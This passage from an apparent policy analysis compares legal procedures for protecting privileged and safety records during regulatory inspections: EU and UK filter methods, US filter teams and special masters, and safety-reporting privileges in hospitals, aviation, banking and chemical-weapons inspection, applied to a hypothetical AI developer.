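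The companies appealed and won the rest in March 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (2023), most of the Commission's evidence for ordering the inspections came from interviews with the supermarkets' suppliers, which it had not recorded properly. The Court of Justice held that the duty to record applied even before the Commission formally opened an investigation, rejecting the General Court's view. Without the interviews, too little evidence remained to justify the inspections.

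A warrant would probably not have caught this error. Under *Roquette*, the national judge does not see the Commission's file, so the judge would have read a summary of the interviews and had no reason to ask how officials had recorded them. Finding the error required a court that had the file and opponents who had a reason to search it for mistakes.

The Commission dropped the investigation in April 2023, weeks after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Casino, Intermarche Fend Off EU Antitrust Probe After Court Win* (2023). It had also carried out inspections in 2019 and opened a formal case that November, IEU Monitoring reports. The ruling annulled only the 2017 decisions, so the Commission may have concluded that its later evidence depended too heavily on the earlier searches. Nobody decided whether the supermarkets had broken the law. The companies had waited six years for the ruling,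 and two of them had faced a formal case for more than three of those years.

The Commission has done better since, with the General Court largely upholding its inspections of Symrise, Michelin and Red Bull, according to LexBlog. Michelin won a partial victory in July 2025, 18 months after the Commission ordered an inspection over suspected price-fixing in tyres. The court found too little evidence to justify the inspection for the period before 16 January 2019, so the Commission cannot use material it seized about that period, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). Michelin did not intend to appeal.

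These challenges test the decision to inspect, not what officials did once inside. According to the law firm Luther, the General Court held in the Red Bull case that a company cannot challenge both the decision and the officials' conduct in one action. In the supermarkets cases, the Court of Justice rejected the companies' argument that EU law gave them too few ways to complain about how officials behave during a raid, as White & Case's *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* notes. A company can complain about the conduct of a raid when it contests a final fine, or sue at once over a serious breach such as the copying of a privileged letter, as Akzo did. If the Commission closes the case without a fine, though, the company may have little reason to spend money on challenging how the raid was conducted.

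### What investigators have already read

By the time of the Michelin ruling, Commission officials had had 18 months to read the files. LexBlog notes that the General Court also approved copying data on site and examining it over long periods at the Commission's offices. The officials may still investigate the years after January 2019, and they will still know what they read about the earlier years.

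How much this matters depends on the kind of record. Suppose the AI Office inspects Fennick, copies the researchers' chat about delaying the release, and then loses in court because it had no good reason to inspect. The chat is not privileged, so the Office could send a written request for all internal messages about the release date. Fennick could object that the request came from the unlawful search, but the Office would reply that any competent regulator would have asked for those messages after the clinic break-in. Fennick's court victory might do little more than delay the Office.

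The outside lawyer's memo is different because, once officials have read it, excluding it stops the regulator from quoting it but not from asking the questions it suggests. Fennick would struggle to prove that a question came from the memo.

Later review therefore protects privileged files only if officials wait for it before reading them. A court can order them to wait, as the German Constitutional Court did in the Volkswagen case, but that order came four months after prosecutors took the files from Jones Day's office.

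## Separating protected files from seized data

Officials who copy a company's server almost always copy its lawyers' advice too. Courts seldom intervene before investigators start reading, so privilege depends on a filter procedure, any method of separating privileged or irrelevant files from seized data before investigators read them. Filter procedures differ mainly in who reads the files first and who can correct a wrong decision.

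### Why officials copy more than they may use

Paper files usually come sorted, so an inspector can leave the legal department's cabinet shut, but an email account mixes everything together. In June 2019 American tax and drug agents searched a law firm in Baltimore because they suspected one of its partners of obstructing an investigation into a client. They copied the partner's whole email account, about 52,000 messages. Only 116 of them came from the client, went to the client or contained the client's surname, according to Judge King's opinion in *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019).

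The firm had asked the agents to copy only emails that matched relevant search terms, but they refused. The government later argued that sorting on the spot was impractical, and that its search terms would have revealed what it was looking for and might have missed relevant emails. These are fair reasons to copy widely, but they don't justify letting investigators read everything they copied.

The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), revised in March 2024, says that inspectors may copy a company's data, including deleted files they recover. It also says they may search employees' own devices that are used for work and found on the premises. That claim now looks too broad, since the Court of Justice's July 2026 ruling on the Portuguese emails generally requires independent approval before such searches.

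### The European Commission's sealed envelopes

When a company tells Commission inspectors that a document is privileged, it must give reasons, such as who wrote it and for whom. The inspectors may ask for a quick look at the heading or layout to check. Squire Patton Boggs' *Can in house lawyers still advise on competition law issues* explains that inspectors cannot insist on this look if it would inevitably reveal the contents. If the dispute continues, the inspectors put a copy in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels.

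The company can then ask the hearing officer, a Commission official who is not part of the investigating team, to read the document and suggest a solution. If that fails, the Commission can formally reject the claim, and the company can challenge the rejection in the General Court. Other officials should not read the document until the company has had the chance to bring that challenge.

In the *Akzo* case, the Commission rejected the company's claims in May 2003 and announced that it intended to open the envelope, according to the judgment on Trans-Lex, a legal database. The General Court did not rule until September 2007. Mr S.'s two emails were never placed in the envelope. Such delays can tempt companies to make weak claims, but the Commission may fine a company that makes clearly unfounded claims just to gain time, according to an OECD (2018) paper.

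The Commission also uses sealed envelopes for data its inspectors have not finished searching. CMS advises companies that officials may copy a whole storage medium without examining it first, even if it holds privileged files, and sort the contents in Brussels. The Commission invites the company to attend the opening of the envelope and the search. Before officials add any file to the case, the company can review their selection and object that a file is privileged or irrelevant.

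The weakness of this second procedure is that officials see the documents before the protected ones are separated out. If an official opens a letter from Fennick's Paris lawyer and decides not to select it, the letter stays out of the file, but the official has already read it. Fennick's only protection is a representative who sits beside the officials and objects before they read such a letter.

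### Seizing first and sifting later in the United Kingdom

In *Bramley* (1999) the English High Court held that police had no power to take away a mass of documents just to sort them elsewhere. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 reversed the effect of that ruling. Investigators with certain search powers, including the competition authority when it has a warrant, may now remove material if sorting it on the premises is not reasonably practicable.

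The investigators must leave a written notice, sort the material as soon as they reasonably can, and return anything privileged. If they cannot separate a privileged file from the rest, for example on a disk that works only as a whole, they may keep it but not use its contents. Anyone with an interest in the material can ask a Crown Court judge to order its return. Once someone applies on the ground of privilege, the investigators must secure the disputed material and not examine or use it until the judge decides.

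The Act does not say who should do the sorting. In practice an independent barrister usually reads the files that may be privileged, but someone has to find those files first. In *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016), a suspect objected to the SFO using its own technical staff for this. The High Court allowed it because the staff only ran search terms to isolate the files, which the barrister then read. That is reasonable if the search terms are good, but any privileged file they miss goes to the investigators without the barrister having read it.

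### What the courts in Strasbourg and Ottawa require

The European Court of Human Rights has not prescribed a particular filter, but it has found several inadequate. In *Wieser and Bicos v Austria* (2007), police searched a lawyer's office in Salzburg. Some officers went through his papers while a representative of the bar watched, and they sealed any document the lawyer disputed. The court found a violation because other officers copied files from his computer without following those safeguards.

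*Robathin v Austria* (2012) concerned a Viennese lawyer whom police suspected of theft and fraud. The bar's representative suggested copying only the files that mentioned the two people involved. The police copied everything, and a panel of judges let them read it all, giving only brief reasons. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because nobody had explained why the narrower set was not enough.

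The most relevant case for regulators is *Vinci Construction and GTM v France* (2015). French competition inspectors took whole mailboxes from two building companies without letting them see beforehand what was being taken or object to particular files. The companies complained to a judge, who accepted that the mailboxes contained lawyers' letters but checked only whether the inspectors had followed the formalities. The European Court of Human Rights held that the judge should have examined the disputed documents and ordered the return of any that were protected.

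In *Särgava v Estonia* (2021), investigators took a lawyer's laptop and phone and searched the contents by keyword. Estonian law had no specific procedure for protecting privileged files on such devices, and it left the choice of keywords to the investigators. The court again found a violation. A keyword search can be a good filter, but not if only the investigators know or control the keywords.

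Canada's Supreme Court had been more specific in *Lavallee* (2002). Under the Criminal Code, police sealed a lawyer's files only if someone claimed privilege, and a client could lose the protection because the lawyer was away or missed a deadline. The Court struck down that procedure and set out rules for searches of law offices. Police must seal all documents before examining them, unless the warrant authorizes otherwise, and try to contact both the lawyer and the client. A judge decides any dispute over privilege, and prosecutors may not inspect the documents beforehand.

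The Canadian rule protects clients who don't know about the search, while the Commission's procedure relies on the company to object. That difference matters little to a company as large as Fennick, whose lawyers would arrive within the hour, but it matters more to customers whose legal correspondence might be on Fennick's servers.

### American filter teams

In US criminal searches, the government often separates protected files from the rest itself. The Justice Department sets up a filter team, or taint team, of agents and lawyers who are not working on the investigation. *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* (Podgor and Metcalf, 2023) reports that the department's manual lets prosecutors choose between a filter team, a judge and an outside reviewer, and that a suspect cannot enforce the manual in court. In 2020 the department's Fraud Section created a permanent unit for this work so that prosecutors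 would not have to assemble a new team each time.

Federal appeals courts disagree about filter teams. The Sixth Circuit's case began with subpoenas to the successor of Venture, a car-parts maker, for papers that might include privileged letters of its former owner, Larry Winget. The government proposed that a filter team return the clearly privileged papers, send the doubtful ones to a judge, and give the rest directly to investigators. In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006), Judge Boggs objected that this left the government in charge of protecting the appellants' privilege. Winget's lawyers would never see the last group of papers, so nobody could correct the team if it wrongly decided that a letter was not privileged.

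The court instead ordered that a special master search the papers for the names of Winget's lawyers and law firms. Winget's lawyers would review the matching papers and list those they claimed as privileged, and the government could challenge the list. Everything else would go to the grand jury. The judges thought filter teams were more acceptable after a search, when the government already has the files.

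In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit rejected a filter team even though the search had already taken place. A magistrate judge had approved the team five days before the search, after hearing only from the government. The team included tax and drug agents as well as lawyers. Its members could label a document not privileged and pass it to the prosecutors without telling the firm, and they could ask the firm's clients directly to waive their privilege.

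King held that only a court can resolve a dispute over privilege, and that the magistrate judge should have waited to see what the agents had taken and to hear from the firm. The same prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting some of the firm's other clients, so team members could have read those clients' private correspondence. The opinion also cites a 2019 ruling about another team in Maryland that had wrongly passed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors.

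The team had gone through most of the material by the time the appeals court stopped its work, a month after the search. The court ordered the magistrate judge to take over, return everything unrelated to the suspect client, and check the rest for privilege.

In *In re Sealed Search Warrant* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, declined to ban filter teams. Agents had searched offices that several related companies shared. Under the approved procedure, the companies' lawyers reviewed the seized files first and claimed privilege where they thought it applied. The filter team could dispute a claim, but nothing went to the investigators unless the companies agreed or a court ordered it. This procedure answered the Sixth Circuit's main objection.

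The Eleventh Circuit's procedure would not necessarily satisfy the Fourth Circuit. While the Baltimore law firm's appeal was pending, the trial judge barred the filter team from sending anything to prosecutors without the firm's or the court's approval, and the appeals court still removed the team. The Eleventh Circuit's procedure is a better model for company searches, where the files mostly belong to one client whose lawyers can sort them quickly. The Fourth Circuit's stricter approach makes more sense for a law firm, which holds the secrets of clients who have nothing to do with the case. None of these rulings binds courts in California, where most large American AI developers are.

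Mistakes are hard to repair under any of these procedures. If a filter team lets privileged material reach prosecutors, they may face a hearing on whether their evidence came from another source. The government told the Sixth Circuit that this risk would make its team cautious. Such caution is plausible when a letter is obviously from a lawyer, but less so when the team thinks a document is unprotected.

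### Judges and special masters as first readers

In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, for evidence against a government contractor accused of keeping secret documents. It was the first time the Justice Department had searched a journalist's home in a national-security leak investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026). Agents took her phone, two laptops and other devices, which held material from almost 1,200 confidential sources.

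In a 2026 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Magistrate Judge William Porter of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the government's proposal to use a filter team. The government's lawyers had conceded that they had probable cause for only a small fraction of the data. They also would not give up the plain-view doctrine, under which officers can use evidence of another crime that they come across during a lawful search. Judge Porter cancelled the part of the warrant that allowed the government to open the data and decided to review the data himself.

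The government objected that this made the magistrate judge a member of the search party, that he lacked the expertise to recognise secret material, and that the review would be unworkable. District Judge Anthony Trenga rejected these objections in May, in the same court's second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). He reasoned that the magistrate judge had not helped to choose or seize the devices, that both sides could help him identify the relevant files, and that the government would face the same technical difficulties.

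Porter (2026) had set out part of the method in an April order. The government proposes search terms, and may show the sensitive ones to the judge alone. The reporter's side can comment on the others and supply a list of people who may have been involved in privileged communications. This addresses the objection the government had raised in Baltimore, because a judge can use the government's search terms without revealing them to the suspect.

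Fennick could not rely on all of the ruling because it rests largely on constitutional and statutory protections for the press. Judge Trenga noted that the *Post* did not seem to argue that privileged letters alone required a judge's review. Such a review could still work for a company. The main limit is judges' time, since the government asked Judge Porter's court for 46 search warrants in the week of the Natanson search. Reviewing 100,000 files at one minute each would take a judge about 42 working weeks.

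A special master has more time, and the parties usually pay the fees. After agents searched the office of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, in 2018, the judge heard both sides before the filter team had read anything, then appointed a special master. When agents later took the devices of Rudy Giuliani, another Trump lawyer, the government asked for a special master. Podgor and Metcalf think a neutral reviewer should be the rule, and criticise a system in which prosecutors can usually choose when to have one.

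### An invented example with 100,000 files

Suppose officials copy 100,000 files from Fennick, of which 2,000 are privileged. The figures in this example are invented. A filter team reads every file and misses one privileged file in twenty, so 100 privileged files reach the investigators. The outside lawyer's memo on the clinic break-in could be one of them.

Search terms can help or harm, depending on how officials use them. If the officials first keep only the files that mention the clinic or the hospital test, they might be left with 5,000. Lawyers probably wrote an unusually large share of those, say 10%, so 500 would be privileged and the team would let 25 through, while Fennick's other privileged files would stay unread.

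If lawyers' names appear in 90% of the privileged files, searching for those names sets aside 1,800 and misses 200. Sending everything else straight to investigators, as in the Sixth Circuit's remedy, would therefore leak twice as many privileged files as using the filter team. But Winget's side supplied the names, so it could reduce that risk by writing a better list. If the filter team also reads the remaining files and again misses one in twenty privileged ones, only 10 get through. That estimate is optimistic, because privileged files that name no lawyer are harder to recognise.

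A second reader would tend to miss the same difficult files as the first. If the second caught only half of the first reader's 100 mistakes, 50 would get through, compared with five if the second missed one in twenty independently of the first. A reader from Fennick's side would probably do better, since Fennick knows which engineers were passing on a lawyer's advice.

| Procedure | Privileged files that reach investigators |
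|---|---|
| No filter | 2,000 |
| One reader | 100 |
| Lawyers' names only | 200 |
| Lawyers' names, then one reader | 10 |
| Two readers with independent errors | 5 |
| Two readers who share half their errors | 50 |
| Terms about the incident, then one reader | 25 |

Officials can check the filter by sampling the files it has cleared. If the first reader withholds no unprivileged files by mistake, 98,100 files are ready to go to the investigators, including the 100 privileged ones. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one privileged file on average, with more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. With a sample of 3,000, that chance falls below 5%. Finding a few privileged files would give the officials reason to check the whole set again before releasing it.

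Small samples are much better at finding large mistakes than small ones. Mondaq's *Check Your Parachute* describes an August 2026 ruling about Arena, an investment firm that had voluntarily given prosecutors more than 22,000 documents, over 5,400 of them privileged. Arena's lawyers had told a contractor to clear any document that contained both a privilege term and one of seven names or other terms, including the name of an Arena lawyer. This released emails that should have been held back. The lawyers had not checked an adequate sample, and the judge held that Arena had lost its privilege over all the privileged documents. These made up about a quarter of the set, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about 25 of them.

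Filters also make mistakes that favour the company. If Fennick's first reader wrongly marks 5% of the 98,000 unprivileged files as privileged, the investigators lose 4,900 files they are entitled to. Almost three-quarters of the 6,800 withheld files would then be unprivileged, possibly including the red-team transcript. The investigators therefore need a privilege log too, and someone neutral to check it.

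In the California litigation over social media and teenagers, Meta has agreed to review its privilege claims again under a special master. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* that the judge had criticised the company's claims and refused to let it use an AI tool to re-review 170,000 documents.

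## How other industries protect safety records

Filters protect only files that are already privileged by law, and Fennick's red-team transcript and researchers' chat are not. Other industries keep similar records, such as a hospital's review of a death or a pilot's account of a near miss. Judges have mostly refused to create a privilege for safety records that no lawyer wrote, but legislators have written special rules for hospitals, aviation, banks and chemical plants.

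### The self-critical analysis privilege

The idea of a privilege for an organisation's criticism of itself comes from a malpractice suit over the treatment of Frank Bredice, who died in December 1966. The plaintiff asked for the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff reviewed his death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request. He thought that doctors would not criticise a colleague's work if their words might be used in a lawsuit, and that the public had an overwhelming interest in frank reviews. The privilege was qualified, so a plaintiff could overcome it in extraordinary circumstances.

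The judge in *Bredice* overstated the risk in predicting that disclosure would end such reviews, because hospitals had to hold them to keep their accreditation. But doctors could easily have said less in them. A local statute later adopted the *Bredice* rule but did not extend it to patients' primary health records, according to *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center*.

A cruise line relied on the same idea in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Its first mate, Kevin Dowling, injured his back in a fall on deck and blamed oil from a leaking fitting. He asked for a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company gave him redacted excerpts from four meetings, and the trial judge let it withhold the rest. Dowling lost, but the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial.

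The appeals judges held that the privilege does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews held before an accident. They expected companies to conduct such reviews anyway, to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. They noted that car makers had continued their safety tests even after an internal memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. They also feared that a privilege would make it much harder to prove that a manufacturer had concealed a known danger.

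The *Dowling* court reasoned convincingly that companies will hold safety reviews even without a privilege, but the *Bredice* court was also concerned with how candidly people speak in them. A shipping line can keep its safety committee and write less candid minutes. Neither court had evidence of how much disclosure reduces candour.

The Ninth Circuit treated investigations of past accidents separately because it thought disclosure was more likely to stifle them. Under *Dowling*, Fennick cannot claim protection for its transcript or its chat, which date from before the release. It could at least argue that the consultant's report on the clinic break-in is protected.

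A privilege for companies' self-evaluations would fail against the FTC. In 1972 TRW, a credit reporting agency, expected a complaint from the FTC and sent its own auditors to check whether its branches were obeying the law. The auditors and branch managers produced 167 reports and responses. In *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980), the D.C. Circuit enforced the FTC's subpoena for these documents. The court noted that courts had apparently always refused the privilege when a government agency sought the documents, and held that the privilege could not defeat an otherwise valid FTC subpoena.

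The Supreme Court also rejected a university's attempt to withhold confidential records. After the University of Pennsylvania denied Rosalie Tung tenure in 1985, she complained of discrimination to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC subpoenaed her file and those of five men who she said had been treated better. The university withheld the confidential evaluations in the files, arguing that colleagues would write less candidly if an agency could read them.

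In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for universities' confidential peer review files. Its main reason was that Congress had given the EEOC access to relevant evidence without an exception for peer review, and the justices regarded balancing confidentiality against access as mainly a matter for legislators. They also saw no principled way to grant the privilege to universities but deny it to law firms and publishers. They thought that the files were likely to contain any "smoking gun" evidence of discrimination, and that although disclosure might make some evaluators less candid, it might lead others to support their opinions with specific examples.

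The privilege still comes up in lower courts, with mixed results. In *Lund v. City of Rockford et al* (2017), a dispute over police internal investigations, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called it "moribund." In *Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts applied it but said it was not clearly established. In March 2026, a federal court held that New York City had waived any such privilege over its review of a suicide in custody by claiming it too late, according to McGuireWoods' *New York City’s “Peer Review” Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers*. A company would be unwise to rely on a privilege this uncertain when deciding what to write down.

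### Hospitals' reports of medical errors

Congress provided much firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can collect information about medical errors and send it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The organisation looks for patterns across many hospitals and advises them. The Act protects the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares and sends for this purpose, as well as its deliberations in the process.

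The statute (govinfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*) blocks civil, criminal and administrative subpoenas for this material. It also bars its use as evidence in lawsuits and professional disciplinary cases, and its release under freedom-of-information requests. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a provider risks a penalty of up to $10,000 per act. Hospitals may not punish staff who report in good faith.

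A few outsiders can still see the material. A hospital can volunteer it to its accrediting body, or to the Food and Drug Administration if it concerns a product the agency regulates, without waiving the privilege. The hospital can also give police material that it reasonably believes they need to deal with a crime. A judge can release material for a criminal case after reading it in private, but only if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

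Regulators therefore depend on records that the Act does not protect. These include medical records, bills and anything a hospital keeps separately from the reporting process. A hospital must also still make every record or report that other laws require. Whether a document is protected can depend on why the hospital prepared it. A witness's written account of an accident can be protected if the hospital prepared it for the patient safety organisation, but not if it wanted the account for handling liability claims. In both cases the witness can testify about what happened.

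Some hospitals seem to have used the Act to evade their regulators. HHS's guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) describes hospitals that kept legally required records only in the protected system and then refused to show them. Others made the required record outside the system, put a copy in it, destroyed the original and withheld the copy. HHS answered that storing a required record in the protected system does not protect it, and that a copy loses its protection if the hospital no longer has the original while it must still keep one. A hospital that keeps the original can still analyse a protected copy. If it is unsure whether a regulator will need a document, it can remove the document from the protected system before reporting it, which ends the protection.

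The Kentucky Supreme Court applied this guidance in *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025). Jones fell on her way to a hospital bathroom in 2022 and broke her hip. She could not remember the fall, and her medical record did not describe it. The hospital withheld an eight-page incident report written that day and a later 40-page analysis of the causes. The court ordered the hospital to produce the incident report because state rules required hospitals to track incidents, but it protected the whole analysis, including its factual parts.

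As in *Upjohn*, Jones could still question the staff and request other documents. The required incident report matters so much because someone wrote it on the day of the incident.

The Eleventh Circuit ruled for a hospital group in *In re Baycare Medical Group, Inc* (2024), a dispute over the privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. Dr Tara Loux sued for discrimination after the group dismissed her over surgical errors, and she sought its files on doctors who had made errors and kept their jobs. The trial judge ordered disclosure because the group also used the files for other purposes, such as internal risk management. The appeals court told the judge to reconsider, holding that a document can be privileged even if reporting to a patient safety organization is not its only purpose. It helped the group's case that it prepared its mandatory reports to Florida in a separate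 system. The EEOC had sought similar evidence about Rosalie Tung's colleagues in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), but Congress had not created a privilege for those files.

State courts are still working out how the Act applies. Wilson Elser's *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Latest to Acknowledge PSQIA Privilege* reports that in July 2025 a Pennsylvania court protected documents that a hospital had produced solely for the reporting system. New York's first appellate ruling on the Act instead ordered disclosure, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026).

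There is little evidence that the Act has made hospitals much safer. *The PSO Program*, by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. These rates can't show what would have happened without the privilege. But HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often missed events because they did not regard them as harm or because recording them was not standard practice, and a privilege addresses neither reason.

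Mandatory reporting also worked badly. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required hospitals to report, and found that the hospitals had reported five. The sample is small, but it suggests that regulators may not get the facts from unprotected records.

The protected reports have not been shared as widely as Congress hoped. HHS OIG found in an earlier report that 31 of 74 patient safety organisations could not contribute to the national database because they did not use its standard format. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* reports that many hospitals value the programme but find its legal protections hard to navigate.

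### Pilots' and airlines' safety reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but only United's pilots had heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. NASA took it over in 1976 so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

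NASA removes names and other identifying details from aviation safety reports before sharing them. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the scheme does not cover. The FAA can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. A pilot who reported an unintentional violation within ten days will usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the violation stays on record. This protection does not apply to pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

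NASA has received about two million reports, so many people evidently trust the promise. The total does not measure how often errors happen, because pilots choose what to report and have the most reason to report when they fear a penalty.

Airlines also run reporting programmes in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union reviews employees' reports. Congress has exempted reports that reach the FAA this way from freedom-of-information requests, but plaintiffs have sometimes obtained them from the airlines. A federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for such reports in a 1997 ruling on a crash near Cali, Colombia, but a Kentucky judge refused to do so in 2008, after a crash at Lexington.

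The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, relies much more on mandatory reporting. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report specified safety events within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority. The employer must also analyse the event and report any safety risk it finds. Staff can report other hazards voluntarily.

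The authority sees the reports but may use them only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability. Its database may not include the names of the people involved. Subject to national criminal law, member states may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report either. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone ignored an obvious risk and fell far short of their professional duty.

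In January 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that the EU regulation on reporting aviation safety incidents keeps such reports confidential even from the press. The Dutch broadcaster RTL had asked its government for reports about the airspace over eastern Ukraine in the period before flight MH17 was shot down in 2014. The rule also makes it harder for the public to find out whether an authority ignored a warning.

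The best evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark, which passed a similar law in 2001. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the promise not to punish.

Promises of leniency have also gone wrong in the United States. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on dozens of aircraft. It reported this under a programme that normally replaces an airline's fine with a warning or a plan to fix the problem. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the aircraft for several days. Two FAA inspectors complained to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The supervisor's closeness to the airline was more to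 blame than the confidentiality, but the leniency programme made the favourable treatment look legitimate.

### Privileged papers that banks give their supervisors

American banking supervisors examine banks regularly and sometimes want to read the legal advice a bank has received. A bank that handed over this advice voluntarily would normally waive the privilege. Since 2006, a federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), has allowed anyone who gives information to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision to keep any existing privilege against everyone else. The statute covers federal, state and foreign supervisors, and a related provision lets American agencies share the papers with one another without waiver.

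A supervisor can read the privileged papers it receives from a bank, but the statute does not settle whether the bank may refuse to provide them. Supervisors have long maintained that their power to examine a bank's records includes privileged ones, and many banking lawyers disagree. Few banks want to dispute this with an agency that examines them every year.

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the agency to the statute that lets banks give regulators privileged papers without waiving privilege against others. Banks worried about sending the bureau such papers, and Congress added the bureau to the statute in December 2012. That suggests this protection matters to banks, although nobody appears to have measured how much more they disclose because of it.

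Selective waiver lets a company give up legal privilege towards one recipient and keep it towards everyone else. Outside banking, federal appeals courts have almost always rejected it. The main exception is a 1978 decision of the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states.

The telephone company Qwest gave the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission more than 220,000 pages of protected documents during investigations of its accounts. The agencies had signed confidentiality agreements, but the agreements left them considerable freedom to use and share the documents. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the Tenth Circuit held that shareholders suing the company could have the documents too. Qwest argued that companies would stop cooperating without selective waiver, which would let a company share protected documents with an agency and still withhold them from others.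 The judges were not persuaded, because Qwest had cooperated with no assurance that the courts would accept selective waiver.

In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result in a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators asked federal prosecutors to investigate a suspected theft of papers from his firm, and gave them privileged documents after they promised in writing to limit disclosure. DC Comics, his clients' opponent, then obtained the documents. The judges reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to be candid with their lawyers, while selective waiver would only encourage them to be candid with the government.

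The judges' reasoning about privilege is sound, but it leaves regulators worse off, because a cautious company won't share its lawyers' investigation with them. A rules committee considered a general form of selective waiver while drafting Federal Rule of Evidence 502, but Congress enacted the rule in 2008 without it. If Fennick sent its outside lawyer's memo to the FTC as a sign of good faith, the clinic's lawyers could probably demand it too.

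### Chemical-weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, protects companies' secrets during inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to commercial plants that make or use certain chemicals. Most visits are routine checks of sites that governments have declared. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty, though no government is known to have requested one.

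Under a procedure called managed access, the country hosting a challenge inspection may restrict what inspectors see. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals. If a site has many similar buildings, the host may let inspectors enter only some of them, as long as the inspectors choose which. The host may not use managed access to hide a breach, and it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the places it restricted have nothing to do with the suspected breach.

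Congress added warrant requirements when it put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998. If an owner refuses an inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Inspectors may not extend a routine inspection to financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. Officials who wilfully disclose a company's confidential information can go to prison.

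The same law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives no such right. Other governments could claim the same exception, which would defeat the purpose of challenge inspections. Routine inspections have a different weakness, because they depend on honest declarations. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and OPCW staff spent years finding gaps in the declaration.

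### What each model lets the supervisor see

In most of these models, the supervisor can read the records or inspect the site, and the law limits what happens to the information afterwards.

| Model | What it covers | Who may see it | Barred uses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patient safety | Reports and analyses for a patient safety organisation | The hospital and the organisation; regulators in narrow cases | Subpoenas, lawsuits, professional discipline | Some hospitals hid required records; no clear fall in harm |
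| US aviation (NASA scheme) | Voluntary reports of errors and hazards | NASA; others see anonymous versions | FAA enforcement, except over accidents and crimes | About two million reports |
| EU aviation | Compulsory and voluntary reports of safety events | Employers and aviation authorities | Blame, liability and most punishment by employers | Danish reports rose sharply under an earlier law |
| US banking | Privileged papers given to supervisors | The supervisor and agencies it shares them with | Treating the submission as waiver towards outsiders | Banks sought the same guarantee for a new agency |
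| Chemical weapons | Sites, equipment and related records | Inspectors, subject to managed access | Disclosure of confidential business information | Routine inspections miss undeclared sites; no known challenge inspection |

The Patient Safety Act is the clearest exception to regulators' access, because it bars them from seeing the protected analysis. That is tolerable only if the hospital also keeps a full record of what happened and the regulator can find out when it hasn't. NASA's scheme withholds the reporter's name from the FAA but passes on the safety lesson, which is usually what a safety regulator needs. Under managed access, the host can keep a particular room or file from an inspector but must still answer the inspector's question.

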